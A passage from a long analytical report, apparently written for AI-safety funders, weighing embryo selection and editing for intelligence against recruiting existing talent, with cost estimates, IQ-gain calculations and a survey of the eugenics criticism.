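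Tie announced her next company, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026. In its launch statement, the company says it will limit its work to research in the United States on severe diseases with well-understood genetic causes. If legislators allow it, the company also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). The statement doesn't include a funding amount or the names of any investors.

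Two of the four editing companies have closed, which is a high rate, but start-ups often fail. Because neither company lasted long enough to test the science, a philanthropist learns more from the closures about the people involved than about the biology. In a field this small, one dispute between founders can end a project, so a donor has to judge the team as carefully as the laboratory plan.

### What the US ban does to investors

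The US Congress prohibits federal funding for research on embryo editing. It also stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, through a condition on the agency's budget that it has renewed repeatedly since 2015. In most states, companies can still use private money to edit embryos in a dish, so investors can fund the research but can't tell when companies would be able to sell the result.

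Suppose investors want a return of 20 percent a year from a company that will have no sales for ten years. Each dollar then has to grow to about $6.20. With only a one-in-four chance that the law will have changed by then, the company has to return about $25 per dollar if it does. Few ordinary venture funds would accept those terms for a controversial product, which may be why the known backers of editing companies are mostly wealthy individuals with strong views about the future.

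Companies have looked for ways around the ban. Preventive is exploring places such as the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard, though it says it won't start human trials until it has established safety. Tie has pointed to several states' "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use experimental treatments. Britain, Australia, the European Union and China also prohibit editing embryos for pregnancy, but Mother Jones reports that China issued rules in 2025 that could allow work on human reproductive cells under government oversight.

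The ban keeps commercial money out, so a philanthropist who wants enhancement is less likely to pay for something an investor would have funded anyway. But the ban could also leave a finished method unused for years, and more laboratory funding would not fix that.

Screening companies don't have this problem. Mother Jones reports that patients already test their embryos for extra chromosomes or single-gene disorders in 44 percent of IVF cycles. A company can add an IQ prediction to those tests at little cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how parents could have another company, Genomic Prediction, test their embryos and then forward the raw data to Nucleus. Nucleus's service cost $5,999 at its launch in June 2025, according to Scientific American's critical article *The Myth of the Designer Baby*.

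### What a 14-point gain means

In September 2026 Nucleus introduced Vitruvian, a set of models that score embryos for inherited traits. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reported in November that Sadeghi said the intelligence model could improve an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. Most parents would take this to mean a child 14 points cleverer than the one they would otherwise have had.

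Nucleus Genomics' technical document makes a smaller claim, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). Among ten embryos, the expected gap between the one with the highest predicted IQ and the one with the lowest is 14.3 points. A couple who didn't use the test would get an embryo picked more or less at random, so the useful comparison is with the average embryo. Nucleus estimates that the embryo with the highest predicted IQ would have an advantage of about 7.2 points over the average.

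The formula behind Branwen's 9-point upper bound gives almost the same answer. The model explains about 19 percent of the variation in intelligence, so the expected gain from the best of ten is

1.54 × √(0.19 × 1/2) × 15 ≈ 7.1 points

The lowest of ten embryos should be as far below the average as the highest is above it, so doubling 7.1 gives the headline figure of 14.2. With five embryos, Nucleus's gap between the highest and lowest is 10.8 points, so the gain over an average embryo is 5.4.

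That formula depends on several assumptions. The one-half, for the genetic variation among siblings, is correct only if people choose partners without regard to the trait. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, objected that this assumption is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the paper on which Nucleus based its calculation. Clever people tend to have children with each other, which increases the differences between families, so differences among siblings make up a smaller share of the population's variation. If partners' genetic scores were correlated at 0.2, the one-half would become 0.4 and the gain would fall from 7.2 points to 6.4. Pachter's objection is sound, but it reduces the gain only modestly unless partners are much more alike than that.

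The 19 percent figure could matter more. Genetic scores partly reflect differences between families, such as wealth and schooling, which don't help in choosing between embryos from the same parents. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that a score for years of education explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* found that about half of the predictive power of scores for intelligence and schooling came from differences between families. Nucleus evaluated its model on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind of test, and this objection is much weaker if the 19 percent holds among siblings. If the true share were half as large, the gain would be 5.1 points.

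The siblings were all of European ancestry. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* acknowledges that predictions get worse the further a couple's ancestry is from that of the people whose data trained the score, which means many couples would gain less.

The headline figure also assumes ten usable embryos, which many couples never get, and a successful pregnancy from the top-ranked one. If that transfer fails and the couple use the second-ranked embryo, the expected gain drops to about 4.7 points. Nobody has tested these estimates on children born after selection. Nucleus began selling the service in June 2025, so the oldest of these children are still babies.

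An average gain also doesn't mean that the company can tell which embryo will have the highest IQ. If a score explains 19 percent of the differences in IQ between siblings, the higher-scoring of two siblings will have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the watchdog also found the company had overstated its accuracy on disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal.

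Specialists are mostly sceptical. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that this kind of screening lacks enough evidence to be offered as a clinical service, and that choosing embryos for intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that the gain is "very minimal". The magazine cites a 2019 calculation that put the gain from choosing the best of five embryos at 2.5 points. By the same formula, a gain of that size implies a score that explains about 4 percent of the variation, so most of the difference between 2.5 points and Nucleus's 5.4 comes from using a score that explains more of it.

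Herasight's published work suggests that the improvement is real. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, the preprint describing its score, reports that the score explains 16.4 percent of the variation in a UK test of fluid intelligence. The company also tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings. This accuracy implies a gain of 6.6 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. Herasight has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable, which makes the similar result somewhat more credible. A gain of 4 to 7 points seems a fair estimate for a couple of European ancestry with ten good embryos.

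A gain of about 7 points is meaningful for a family but tiny for AI risk, since it covers only a fifteenth of the distance from an average IQ to Benson-Tilsen's target of 205. Better scores will help slowly, because the gain rises only with the square root of the variation they explain. Doubling that variation from 19 to 38 percent would raise the gain to about 10 points.

### How much of the money aims at intelligence, or at AI risk?

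Preventive says all of its $30 million is for preventing disease. Nucleus has built models to predict both disease and other traits, including intelligence. It launched nine disease models in October 2025, according to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025). It also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Nucleus advertises intelligence prominently, but its product covers many other traits. The share of its money that goes to intelligence is not public; a quarter would be $8 million.

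Herasight sells IQ predictions for embryos, but its communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, told Mother Jones that looking at a predicted score in isolation is "borderline nonsense" and that clients should consider serious health risks first. Orchid says it doesn't predict IQ, though it does screen for intellectual disability.

Some critics think the companies' stated disease aims are a cover. Fyodor Urnov, who directs therapeutic research at Berkeley's Innovative Genomics Institute, says the embryo-editing companies' sole purpose is "baby improvement". Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, also doubts the stated aims because she thinks the companies' backers are ultimately interested in intelligence. Some of the backers' statements give her view some support. Altman wrote in 2017 that genetic enhancement "is going to happen",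 in a sentence that also mentioned superhuman AI. Armstrong has described a future clinic that makes thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin cells, screens the embryos and edits the parents' favourite. That is close to the technology Benson-Tilsen wants.

But an investor's private hopes don't determine what a company builds. Preventive has told the public that it works on disease, and it would have to persuade regulators of that too. Nucleus has to sell to parents this year. Neither company has a reason to choose a project that might produce a few exceptional alignment researchers in 2060 over one that brings in customers sooner. Since Bootstrap closed, no company in the table has AI risk as a stated purpose, so almost none of this private money is dedicated to reducing it.

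A philanthropist who invests alongside these people may also have little control over the result. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaires from taking over the technology, he said he hadn't thought about it that much. A donor could partly address this by funding a company only if it agrees to publish its scores and safety data, or to license its methods to others. Companies with plenty of private capital would probably refuse, but a company in Bootstrap's position might well have agreed.

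### Do disease companies build the same tools anyway?

Origin's research plan covers more accurate editing, checks for unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and ways to reduce mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. Strong enhancement and treatment of inherited disease through embryo editing both need all three.

Academic laboratories are working on the same problems, though the two groups described here were not trying to increase intelligence. In June 2026 a group of university and industry researchers led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which swaps single DNA letters without cutting both strands, to correct harmful variants of two genes in human embryos. According to an account of the preprint carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), the efficiency was relatively high but clinical use is still some way off.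 University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) announced the same month that scientists had used base editing to find out what a gene does in early embryos.

Disease work, however, falls well short of what enhancement requires. Correcting an inherited disease usually takes one edit to a well-understood gene, while raising intelligence would take hundreds of edits, each with a tiny effect. If each edit had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harmful unintended change, a clinic making one edit per embryo would damage one embryo in 1,000, which it might consider acceptable, but a clinic making 500 edits per embryo would damage 39 percent of them. Sequencing could catch some of the damage, but a disease company has little reason to make its tools hundreds of times safer than its own patients need.

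Other industries do have a reason to make many edits at once. eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people, and Colossal edits many genes at a time in its animals. Their methods would still have to be adapted to human embryos or the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and meet a far higher standard of safety. That work has no customers at present, and a grant for it would be the least likely to duplicate what investors already pay for.

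## Is it cheaper to recruit exceptional people who already exist?

Enhancement would produce exceptional people decades from now, but many thousands of them are already alive. If ability follows a normal curve, the world's 8.2 billion people should include roughly these numbers:

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | People alive at or above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 260,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 2,350 |
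| 6 | 190 | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 0.01 |

The last row means there is about a 1 percent chance that even one such person exists. A little over half of the people in the other rows are of working age. To get ten recruits, a funder would have to persuade about 1 in 15,000 working-age people at four standard deviations, or 1 in 130 at five. At six, there are only four or five working-age adults to ask. A funder who thinks alignment needs people with IQs of 160 or 175 can therefore try to recruit them, but one who accepts Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations has to rely on enhancement to produce them.

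In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that surviving AGI probably means solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. He therefore aims well beyond the most intelligent people alive, but stops at seven standard deviations above the mean because bigger changes to how people are made carry more risk. However, most of the most able people alive have never worked on alignment.

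### How far the curve can be trusted

IQ tests can't find these people reliably. Publishers turn raw scores into IQs by comparing them with a sample of perhaps a few thousand people, and a sample of 2,000 has only a 6 percent chance of including anyone more than four standard deviations above the mean. A publisher would have to test about 35 million people to find ten above five standard deviations, so an IQ of 175, which is at that level, is an extrapolation. It is also probably too high, because some top scorers were lucky. If a test has a reliability of 0.95, which is very good, the best estimate for someone who scores 175 is 171.

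Extrapolating from the normal curve is no safer. Publishers scale IQ scores to fit the curve, which partly explains why it fits well in the middle. Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group with the same average ability but one and a half times the usual spread. The number of people above three standard deviations would rise by less than 2 percent, which an ordinary study would miss. Yet the world would have about 270 people above six standard deviations instead of 8, and about a dozen above seven. A slightly thinner tail would leave nobody above six. In practice, a recruiter would have to ignore IQ and look at what people have done.

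### Talent that goes unused

The results of the International Mathematical Olympiad are a useful record of very able teenagers. Each country can send up to six school students to this yearly contest, which has six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much each person had published by 2015, how often others cited the work, and who had won a Fields Medal. They started from the full list of contestants, so their sample wasn't limited to people who later succeeded.

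Scores predicted later work even within this group. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. That ratio is rough, since only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal.

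Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than equally high scorers from rich countries. They also published 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that those who didn't pursue mathematics had moved into other academic fields or prominent industry jobs. They couldn't establish the cause. Weak universities and the need to earn a living are likely reasons, but some of these contestants may have trained harder for the contest, or entered mainly to win a university place.

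Closing the gap would raise the contestants' total publications by only about 10 percent and their citations by 17 percent. Far more talent is probably lost before the contest. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but win 64 percent of the gold medals. If other countries produced students of that standard at the same rate, there would be more than four times as many. This overstates the loss, because each country can send only six contestants, which favors the dozens of small rich countries over populous ones like India. Even so, finding some of this lost talent looks far easier than creating more through intelligence enhancement.

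In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) checked how well such contests pick out future leaders by matching 2,125 winners of major science prizes between 2010 and 2023 with the results of five international science olympiads. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a prize, compared with one in 862 alumni of Caltech, the most successful university they examined. The medallists' names are public, so a recruiter could write to them all for almost nothing. But 95 percent of the prizewinners had never taken part in an olympiad, so a recruiter who used only these lists would miss them.

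### Could anyone pay Terence Tao?

Alignment researchers have talked for years about hiring the best living mathematicians, usually citing Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. In 2022 a user, P., posted a draft email to Tao on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, and asked readers for reasons not to send it. The post quoted Yudkowsky, who had said of Tao that MIRI would "absolutely pay him". But Yudkowsky also said his advisers had always told him that nobody can pay people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them, and that experience with university professors had confirmed this.

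Readers disliked the email more than the idea. They thought it was pushy, since Tao had no reason to trust a stranger about which problems were urgent, and they worried that each clumsy approach would make him less willing to listen to the next. Several thought a friend or another professor should ask him instead. One reader also disputed the advisers' claim, pointing out that Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, had left MIT for a hedge fund, and that Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. The reader didn't know how important money had been in any of these cases.

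The same reader suggested Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had said he might take a year's leave to work on alignment. Another comment in the thread put his price at $500,000. Soon afterwards Aaronson announced that he would spend a year on alignment at OpenAI. The best-known result of his time there is a way to watermark AI-written text, which helps people recognise such text but doesn't make an AI pursue the right goals. This is one case, but it suggests that a brilliant newcomer may do something useful without addressing the central problem.

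A commenter on *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* complained of hearing the proposal to recruit Tao several times a year, justified only by his fame for being clever. This is a fair criticism of people who want Tao in particular, but less fair to the general idea of recruiting exceptional people, because a funder who might spend a fortune creating such people should first find out what the existing ones can do.

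By 2026 some of them had become interested in AI safety without help from philanthropists. Jacob Tsimerman, who had a perfect score at the 2004 Olympiad, won a Fields Medal in July and announced at the winners' press conference that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time. According to Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), a Chinese news report, the immediate trigger was an OpenAI model's disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the result, and had once tried the same approach but given up because it would have taken too long. He has stopped accepting doctoral students because he thinks the profession may disappear,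 and is compiling a reading list for mathematicians who want to follow him.

In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). It is too early to judge what he will achieve. Yudkowsky's advisers were probably right that interest matters more than money, but they didn't foresee how quickly interest could change.

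Green (2026) announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president about their worries over the speed of AI development. Tao supports the letter but was ineligible to sign because of his collaborations with the AI industry. Five days before Green's announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), about the conflict between AI companies' aims and those of mathematicians. People who worry about AI and distrust the companies may prefer an independent employer, which a philanthropist could fund.

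### What fellowships and grants cost

MATS, a fellowship for people entering AI safety, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Ryan Kidd, who gave this figure when answering donors' questions for MATS before its 2026 programmes, also said that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 percent have founded organisations or teams in the field. If the same share of new fellows go on to work on AI safety, the cost is about $51,000 for each one who does.

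The price has probably risen. MATS's 12-week program starting in January 2027 offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing. That comes to as much as $62,000 per fellow before housing, meals, travel and staff.

MATS says its fellows have co-written more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. Fellows also helped start Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and its chief executive says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without the fellowship. However, paper and citation counts don't measure how much the work has reduced risk.

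Some of the fellows would have entered the field anyway. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about what the fellowship had done for them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional contacts. So the fellowship partly works by helping able people prove themselves to employers, which is useful but doesn't add to the world's supply of ability. The results probably overstate the programme's benefits, as MATS acknowledges, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

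The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project seeks out established experts from other fields. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports that it funded 60 of the more than 800 applications it received from 42 countries. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict. The average grant is £450,000 (about $600,000), but these researchers keep their university posts, so a grant may buy only part of their attention.

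Neither scheme is short of applicants. MATS had about 2,200 for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and the Alignment Project turned away more than nine in ten. The institute had promised another round for that summer, but its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. A funder could pay to find out how many of the rejected applicants were good enough, though many may not have been.

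### What holds recruits back would often hold enhanced people back too

Exceptional ability doesn't guarantee interest. Gaule and his co-authors ran a randomised trial that offered advanced training to exceptional mathematics students. Those who participated fully gained 0.66 standard deviations, but about half of the students offered a place barely took part. Students' backgrounds and earlier results explained only about a tenth of the difference in engagement. A recruiter should therefore expect many refusals that are hard to predict.

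Enhanced people could also refuse to work on alignment. Only 22 percent of the Olympiad contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, even though they had excelled at it, and enhanced children would have no such tie to alignment. But they would have no earlier career to give up, and alignment might be an ordinary profession by the time they grew up. Lack of interest is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to recruiting a 45-year-old professor than to recruiting an enhanced 20-year-old.

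It is harder to judge whether exceptional people would be good at alignment research. The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared OpenAI's recruitment of Tsimerman to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a student can find within hours. Alignment researchers often have to work out what the problem is and whether an experiment bears on it, and a great mathematician may be no better at this than anyone else. A funder can discover a bad fit by paying someone for a trial year. With reprogenetics, parents would choose genes that predict test scores, and it would take about 20 years to learn whether the children were suited to alignment research.

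AI companies also outbid everyone else. Huxiu puts total pay for senior scientists at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for a tenured professor. Matching the $1.5 million for ten people would cost a philanthropist $15 million a year. xquant found in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* that OpenAI was already among the top four employers of gold medallists. The companies fund some safety work themselves, but they could move a safety researcher to making AI more powerful. They would bid even more for someone with an IQ of 205, so enhancement would make this problem worse unless governments have halted AI development by the time enhanced people can be hired.

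Enhancement might help most with the lack of well-posed problems. The UK AI Security Institute has tried to supply some by publishing a list of research questions, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and it can give grantees an experienced alignment researcher to talk to. Benson-Tilsen could reply that posing the right question takes an IQ of 205. He may be right, but people working on better questions now would make the field easier to enter for recruits this decade and for enhanced people later.

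### Ten more researchers by each route

The next table shows estimates of what a funder would pay for ten alignment researchers who would otherwise have done something else. The costs of a fellowship, a grant, a trial year and an enhanced child are based on the figures above or on Benson-Tilsen's rough guess of $100,000 for enough genetic selection to add 50 IQ points. The scholarship cost and all the success rates are assumptions. The estimates exclude salaries after recruitment and the cost of developing enhancement.

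| Route | Assumptions | Cost of ten | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | $80,000 each; 80% stay, and half of those would have come anyway | $2 million | About 1 year |
| Grants to experts in other fields | $600,000 each; half bring in one new person | $12 million | 1–2 years |
| Trial years for leading scientists | $500,000 each; one in five stays | $25 million | 1–3 years |
| Scholarships for gifted teenagers in poor countries | $200,000 each; 5% enter alignment as a result | $40 million | About 10 years |
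| Enhanced people above IQ 175 | $100,000 a child; 5% enter alignment | $420 million | About 41 years |
| Enhanced people above IQ 205 | The same | $160 billion | About 41 years |

The last row is so expensive because adding 50 points to average children raises their mean IQ only to 150. If they vary as much as the general population, about 1 in 8,100 will reach 205. If 5 percent of those choose alignment, producing ten researchers would take 1.6 million enhanced children. Starting with parents whose children would have averaged 130 without enhancement cuts that to about 4,200 children and the cost to $420 million, assuming the same variation.

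The rows aren't directly comparable, since most fellows will be far below an IQ of 175. An advocate of enhancement would also object that parents, not the funder, would pay for the children. Suppose $1 billion of research made the method work and parents then used it to have ten million children. About 480,000 of them would be above 175. If 5 percent of those chose alignment, the field would gain 24,000 researchers at $42,000 each, less than the likely price of a fellowship. Recruiters could never find that many, because only about 1,300 people of working age are at that level now.

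Those researchers are useful only if AGI hasn't arrived first. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 41 years is 12 percent, so each researcher who arrives in time costs about $340,000 on average. That is still less than the $2.5 million for each leading scientist in the table. If the yearly chance is 20 percent, the cost rises to about $390 million each. Both figures are too low, since they assume that the research succeeds and that all ten million children are born at once. Enhancement can therefore cost less than recruitment only if AGI is slow to arrive and parents adopt the method on a huge scale. For the next ten or hundred researchers, recruitment is much cheaper.

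Recruitment could also test Benson-Tilsen's claim that living people can't solve the problem. For $15 million, a funder could pay ten leading mathematicians $500,000 a year for three years and know the result by about 2030. Failure would be weak evidence for his claim, but if even one mathematician found a promising new approach, the case for waiting for someone with an IQ of 205 to grow up would be much weaker.

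## Why have AI-safety funders mostly stayed away?

Cost could explain why funders have stayed away, since direct AI safety work and recruiting living researchers were both cheaper than enhancement on the earlier illustrative figures. But no large AI-safety funder seems to have published such a comparison, or any other reason for leaving enhancement out. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen objects to this silence. He accepts that effective altruists may reject the idea without debating it, but thinks they owe other people a public statement if they have done so.

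Jaan Tallinn's 2026 round is the main exception. The other funders' reasons for staying away must be inferred from what they have said about other subjects.

### What Good Ventures has said

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 14 June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and that by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. It said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin", because its leaders need time and energy to engage with each one. It also said that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

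Good Ventures didn't list the sub-causes it had stopped funding. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger (2024), gave research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration as one example of a new area the foundation would not fund. Rethink Priorities, a research group and grantee, wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that the foundation had also stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. None of the three mentioned human enhancement. The closest mention is in a reader's list of abandoned areas, which includes "gene editing", but the reader was mainly describing animal welfare and didn't know whether editing in humans was affected.

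Good Ventures had no known enhancement programme to close, and its default of not funding new causes would have excluded enhancement without anyone having to consider it. That default loosened a little in October 2025, when it became open to grants on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, but nobody mentioned enhancement then either.

Moskovitz gave a fuller account in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence are "more finite than capital", and that he puts some of his own energy into nearly every cause he funds. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time but still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he would rather have someone who feels strongly about it take over. He also worried that work on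 digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

When a reader guessed that Good Ventures was mainly avoiding harm to its founders' reputation and other downsides of funding "weird" things, Moskovitz at first agreed. He later withdrew the answer because people took him to mean only bad publicity, when he also cared about what he was responsible for. He no longer wanted to wake up to find that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He was willing to give up some expected good to avoid that, so evidence that enhancement is cost-effective might not change his mind.

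The table separates what funders have said from what other people suppose.

| Reason | Who has given it | What they were talking about |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Good Ventures, in public | Small causes in general |
| Short timelines | Several funders in private, according to Benson-Tilsen | Reprogenetics |
| Reputation | Moskovitz, as one cost among several | Digital minds and other "weird" causes |
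| Moral objection | Critics on the EA Forum | Reprogenetics, which they call eugenics |
| Lack of biological expertise | Benson-Tilsen, anticipating what sceptics would say | Reprogenetics |
| Legal risk | No funder, as far as is publicly known | – |

Short timelines are the only reason funders have reportedly given for not funding enhancement itself, and the report comes from the person they turned down. Lack of expertise is a reasonable worry for a small fund that employs only AI specialists. It is a less convincing reason for Coefficient Giving, which has funded biomedical research for years. Benson-Tilsen, who isn't a trained biologist, has offered to pay an expert chosen by the sceptics to examine his arguments. Legal risk is an even weaker reason, because a private foundation can fund laboratory research in most American states.

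Coefficient Giving could also work on enhancement with money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Good Ventures, the organisation's main funder, was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors, and in 2024 it said it was open to working in areas Good Ventures had left if a new donor wanted to fund them. A donor who wanted advice on enhancement could therefore ask for it.

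### What eugenicists did

Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving a population through breeding. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and those they considered unfit to have fewer. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. More than 30 American states eventually had one, and together they sterilised at least 60,000 people. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law, then murdered well over 200,000 disabled people and psychiatric patients. Some of the staff who ran those killings later ran extermination camps.

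American psychologists used early IQ tests to label people "feeble-minded", and officials used the label to decide whom to lock up and sterilise. A company that ranks embryos by predicted IQ is doing something very different because it doesn't force anyone to take part. But it uses a descendant of the same measure and sells the idea that a child with a higher score is a better one to have.

Some people in the industry make the link to eugenics themselves. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly wrote a 2018 paper called "Defending Eugenics". According to Mother Jones, he worried in it that successful, well-educated women were having too few children, and that this would harm the gene pool over time. Galton shared this concern about who reproduces. Elon Musk has said he stayed out of genetic optimisation because of "the Hitler problem".

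Justifying enhancement by AI risk brings it closer to eugenics. Parents who choose an embryo may only want a healthy or clever child, but a funder who pays for the technology to prevent an AI catastrophe wants society to contain more people of a particular kind, as Francis Galton did. The funder's reason is much better than Galton's, and she needn't coerce anyone, but the resemblance critics notice is real.

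### The critics' case

The Center for Genetics and Society has campaigned against heritable gene editing for more than two decades. It argues that eugenics could arise without a dictator, because a market in which richer parents buy genetic advantages could create inherited classes. The news digest beside the Center's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* includes a November 2026 NPR programme about Silicon Valley's obsession with IQ. The programme's summary describes the history of intelligence testing as full of "bunk race science and eugenics".

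The philosopher David Thorstad criticises effective altruism on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He has written a series on "human biodiversity", a modern name for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. *Human biodiversity part 4 Astral Codex Ten*, a forum post summarising one instalment, describes that instalment as a critical history of how the blogger Scott Alexander has dealt with these ideas. Thorstad worries less about embryo selection than about the judgement of a community that treats race science as an interesting open question.

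Readers objected that he quotes offensive views without refuting them and takes at least one joke too seriously. The person who shared the post partly agreed, but thought bad publicity mattered far less than the possibility that effective altruists were being taken in by junk science. That possibility matters to a funder, who would depend on people from these circles to judge enhancement proposals. If they are too easily persuaded about genetics and race, they may be too easily persuaded about gene editing as well. To guard against this, the funder could pay outside geneticists to review the proposals.

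In March 2026, a critic replied to *New cause area* that reopening discussion of "any form of eugenics" undermines effective altruists' work in the global south and threatens their credibility in global health. The critic, who was "tired of having to write this comment every 6 months", added that it also drives away people who would make excellent members of the movement, because eugenics has been used to justify oppression and genocide against their racial groups. In the critic's view, these harms follow even if nobody mentions race, and nobody in the community has the tact to avoid them.

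The critic gave no example of a health project that had lost a partner, but it could plausibly happen. An African health ministry might learn that the donor behind its malaria programme also funds research on breeding more intelligent people, and wonder whether the donor looks down on its citizens. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on global health, so it has more such partnerships to lose than a donor who funds only AI safety.

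Another commenter accepted that Benson-Tilsen wants to avoid coercion and racism but pointed out that voters or dictators, not he, will decide how people use the technology. The commenter expected that if Bulgarians adopted enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with everyone else, that they wouldn't form a distinct group. That answer is convincing for gains of a few IQ points but much less so for the 50-point gains he hopes for, especially if one country has them and its neighbour doesn't.

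### Bostrom's email

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The encyclopaedia article *Nick Bostrom* quotes him as calling the email disgusting and repudiating it completely. The head of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students she was "appalled and upset". The university investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded in August that he wasn't a racist and that his apology was sincere.

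The email wasn't about enhancement, but Bostrom co-wrote the 2014 paper on embryo selection that gave the field much of its academic standing. In his apology, he also said he didn't support eugenics as most people understand the word, but noted that bioethicists sometimes use it to cover parents' access to genetic screening. Any journalist looking into an enhancement grant will find all this within minutes.

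The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a one-paragraph post, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the statement made a false claim and pretended to speak for a community it didn't represent. His reply was popular, with a score of 177. The movement couldn't agree on how to condemn a 27-year-old email, so it would probably find it hard to explain a new grant for raising intelligence through genetics.

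### Manifest 2024

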